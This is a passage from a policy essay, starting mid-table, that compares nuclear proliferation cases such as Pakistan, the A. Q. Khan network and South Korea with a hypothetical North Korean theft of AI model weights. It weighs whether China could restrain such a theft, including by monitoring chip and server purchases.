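| China and the Syrian reactor, 2007 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | No known penalty |
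| US and Pakistan's bomb, 1980s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Tolerated, with limits |
| China and Pakistan's bomb, 1980s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Helped |
| US and Khan's sales, 2004 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Sales stopped; pardon accepted |
| China and a North Korean theft of weights | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | Probably tolerated |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because once we know that a patron used its leverage, it is easy to conclude that it could do so without sacrificing too much. The conditions also overlap, since a patron has more to lose by applying pressure when it has a rival for the client, as the United States had in China over Pakistan and China now has in Russia over North Korea. The changes in American policy on Pakistan are better evidence that the most important condition is having leverage the patron can use without sacrificing too much, since they happened within one case.

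If North Korea stole model weights, China would probably learn of it too late, and Russia is a rival patron. China gets half a point for leverage because it would lose a lot by cutting off North Korea's trade but little by arresting a hacker in Shenyang. Warning of an attempted theft would add a point, and a lasting quarrel between Kim and Putin would add another. The score would then be 3, the same as in 2003–06, when China pressed North Korea but failed to stop it.

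Patrons have also misjudged whether a client's weapons would hurt them. Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme, and A. Q. Khan then supplied three of America's adversaries. China helped Pakistan against India, and Pakistani centrifuges probably ended up in North Korea, on China's own border. This history gives Washington one of its better arguments to Beijing about a stolen AI model, because it doesn't require China to care about American losses.

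The Cold War is a more hopeful precedent. Coe and Vaynman, as summarised by H-Diplo/ISSF, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. A similar bargain on AI would have to cover American partners too. If hackers in an allied country stole the weights of a closed Chinese model, Washington would have to treat them as it wants Beijing to treat North Korean hackers.

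### How far a stolen model resembles a bomb

Restraint in these cases depended on having time to intervene. Washington learned of South Korea's plans about six years before it expected a bomb, and Park still had to buy a plant from France, which could refuse to deliver it. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from Khan, which required about a million parts in total, and ships carrying parts can be stopped. A thief can copy an AI model in hours, without a factory, and China might hear of the theft only afterwards. Even if China then pressed Kim as hard as Washington pressed Park, it could still have no way to get every copy back.

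Stolen model weights are more like Khan's blueprints than his centrifuges. The Dutch never recovered the blueprints, and Swiss investigators later found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to members of his network. But Pakistan needed more than two years after Khan's return to enrich any uranium, and until the mid-1980s to make enough for a weapon. With stolen weights, the delay would be weeks or months.

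A patron would also find it harder to settle for limits on how its client uses a stolen AI model. Pakistan could keep an untested bomb for years and still hope that it would deter India, but North Korea would gain almost nothing from a model it didn't use. Washington could check from a distance whether Pakistan had tested a bomb. Most uses of a model would be secret, and China has no similar way to check a promise not to use one for hacking.

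Chips are the part of the problem most like the French plant. North Korea would have to buy or rent the servers for a large operation from abroad. China could watch for large shipments and tell its cloud companies to check their customers, without accusing Kim of anything or threatening his economy. If Russia did the same, these steps could limit the scale of the operation, but a single server would probably escape notice.
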